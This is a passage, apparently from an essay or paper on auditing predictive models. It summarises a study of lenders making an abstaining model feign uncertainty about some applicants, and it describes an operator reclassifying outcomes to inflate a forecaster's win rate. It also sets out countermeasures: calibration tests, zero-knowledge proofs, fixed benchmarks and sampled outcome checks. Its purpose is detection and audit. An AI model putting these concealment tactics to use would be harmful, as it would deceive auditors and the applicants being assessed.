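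*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) studies a similar problem in models that abstain when uncertain. A lender could make its model artificially unsure about certain applicants and send them into a long review instead of rejecting them. A calibration test can expose this because the model is right more often than its stated confidence implies. The paper adds a zero-knowledge proof that the deployed model produced the confidence values in the test. The method works only if the test data include enough cases from the affected group. An auditor of forecasts would likewise need the model's probabilities for cases in which it issued no forecast.

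The forecaster may also record the outcomes. Reclassifying 100 of the 900 small-cap losses as wins would raise the win rate from 55% to 60% and hide the entire skew. The operator could do this without falsifying prices, because whether a stock beat its benchmark can depend on the choice of index and closing time. The auditor should fix these choices before the forecasts begin and take the prices directly from the exchange. For events without a public source, such as whether a private borrower missed a payment, the auditor could check a random sample of outcomes with the borrowers.
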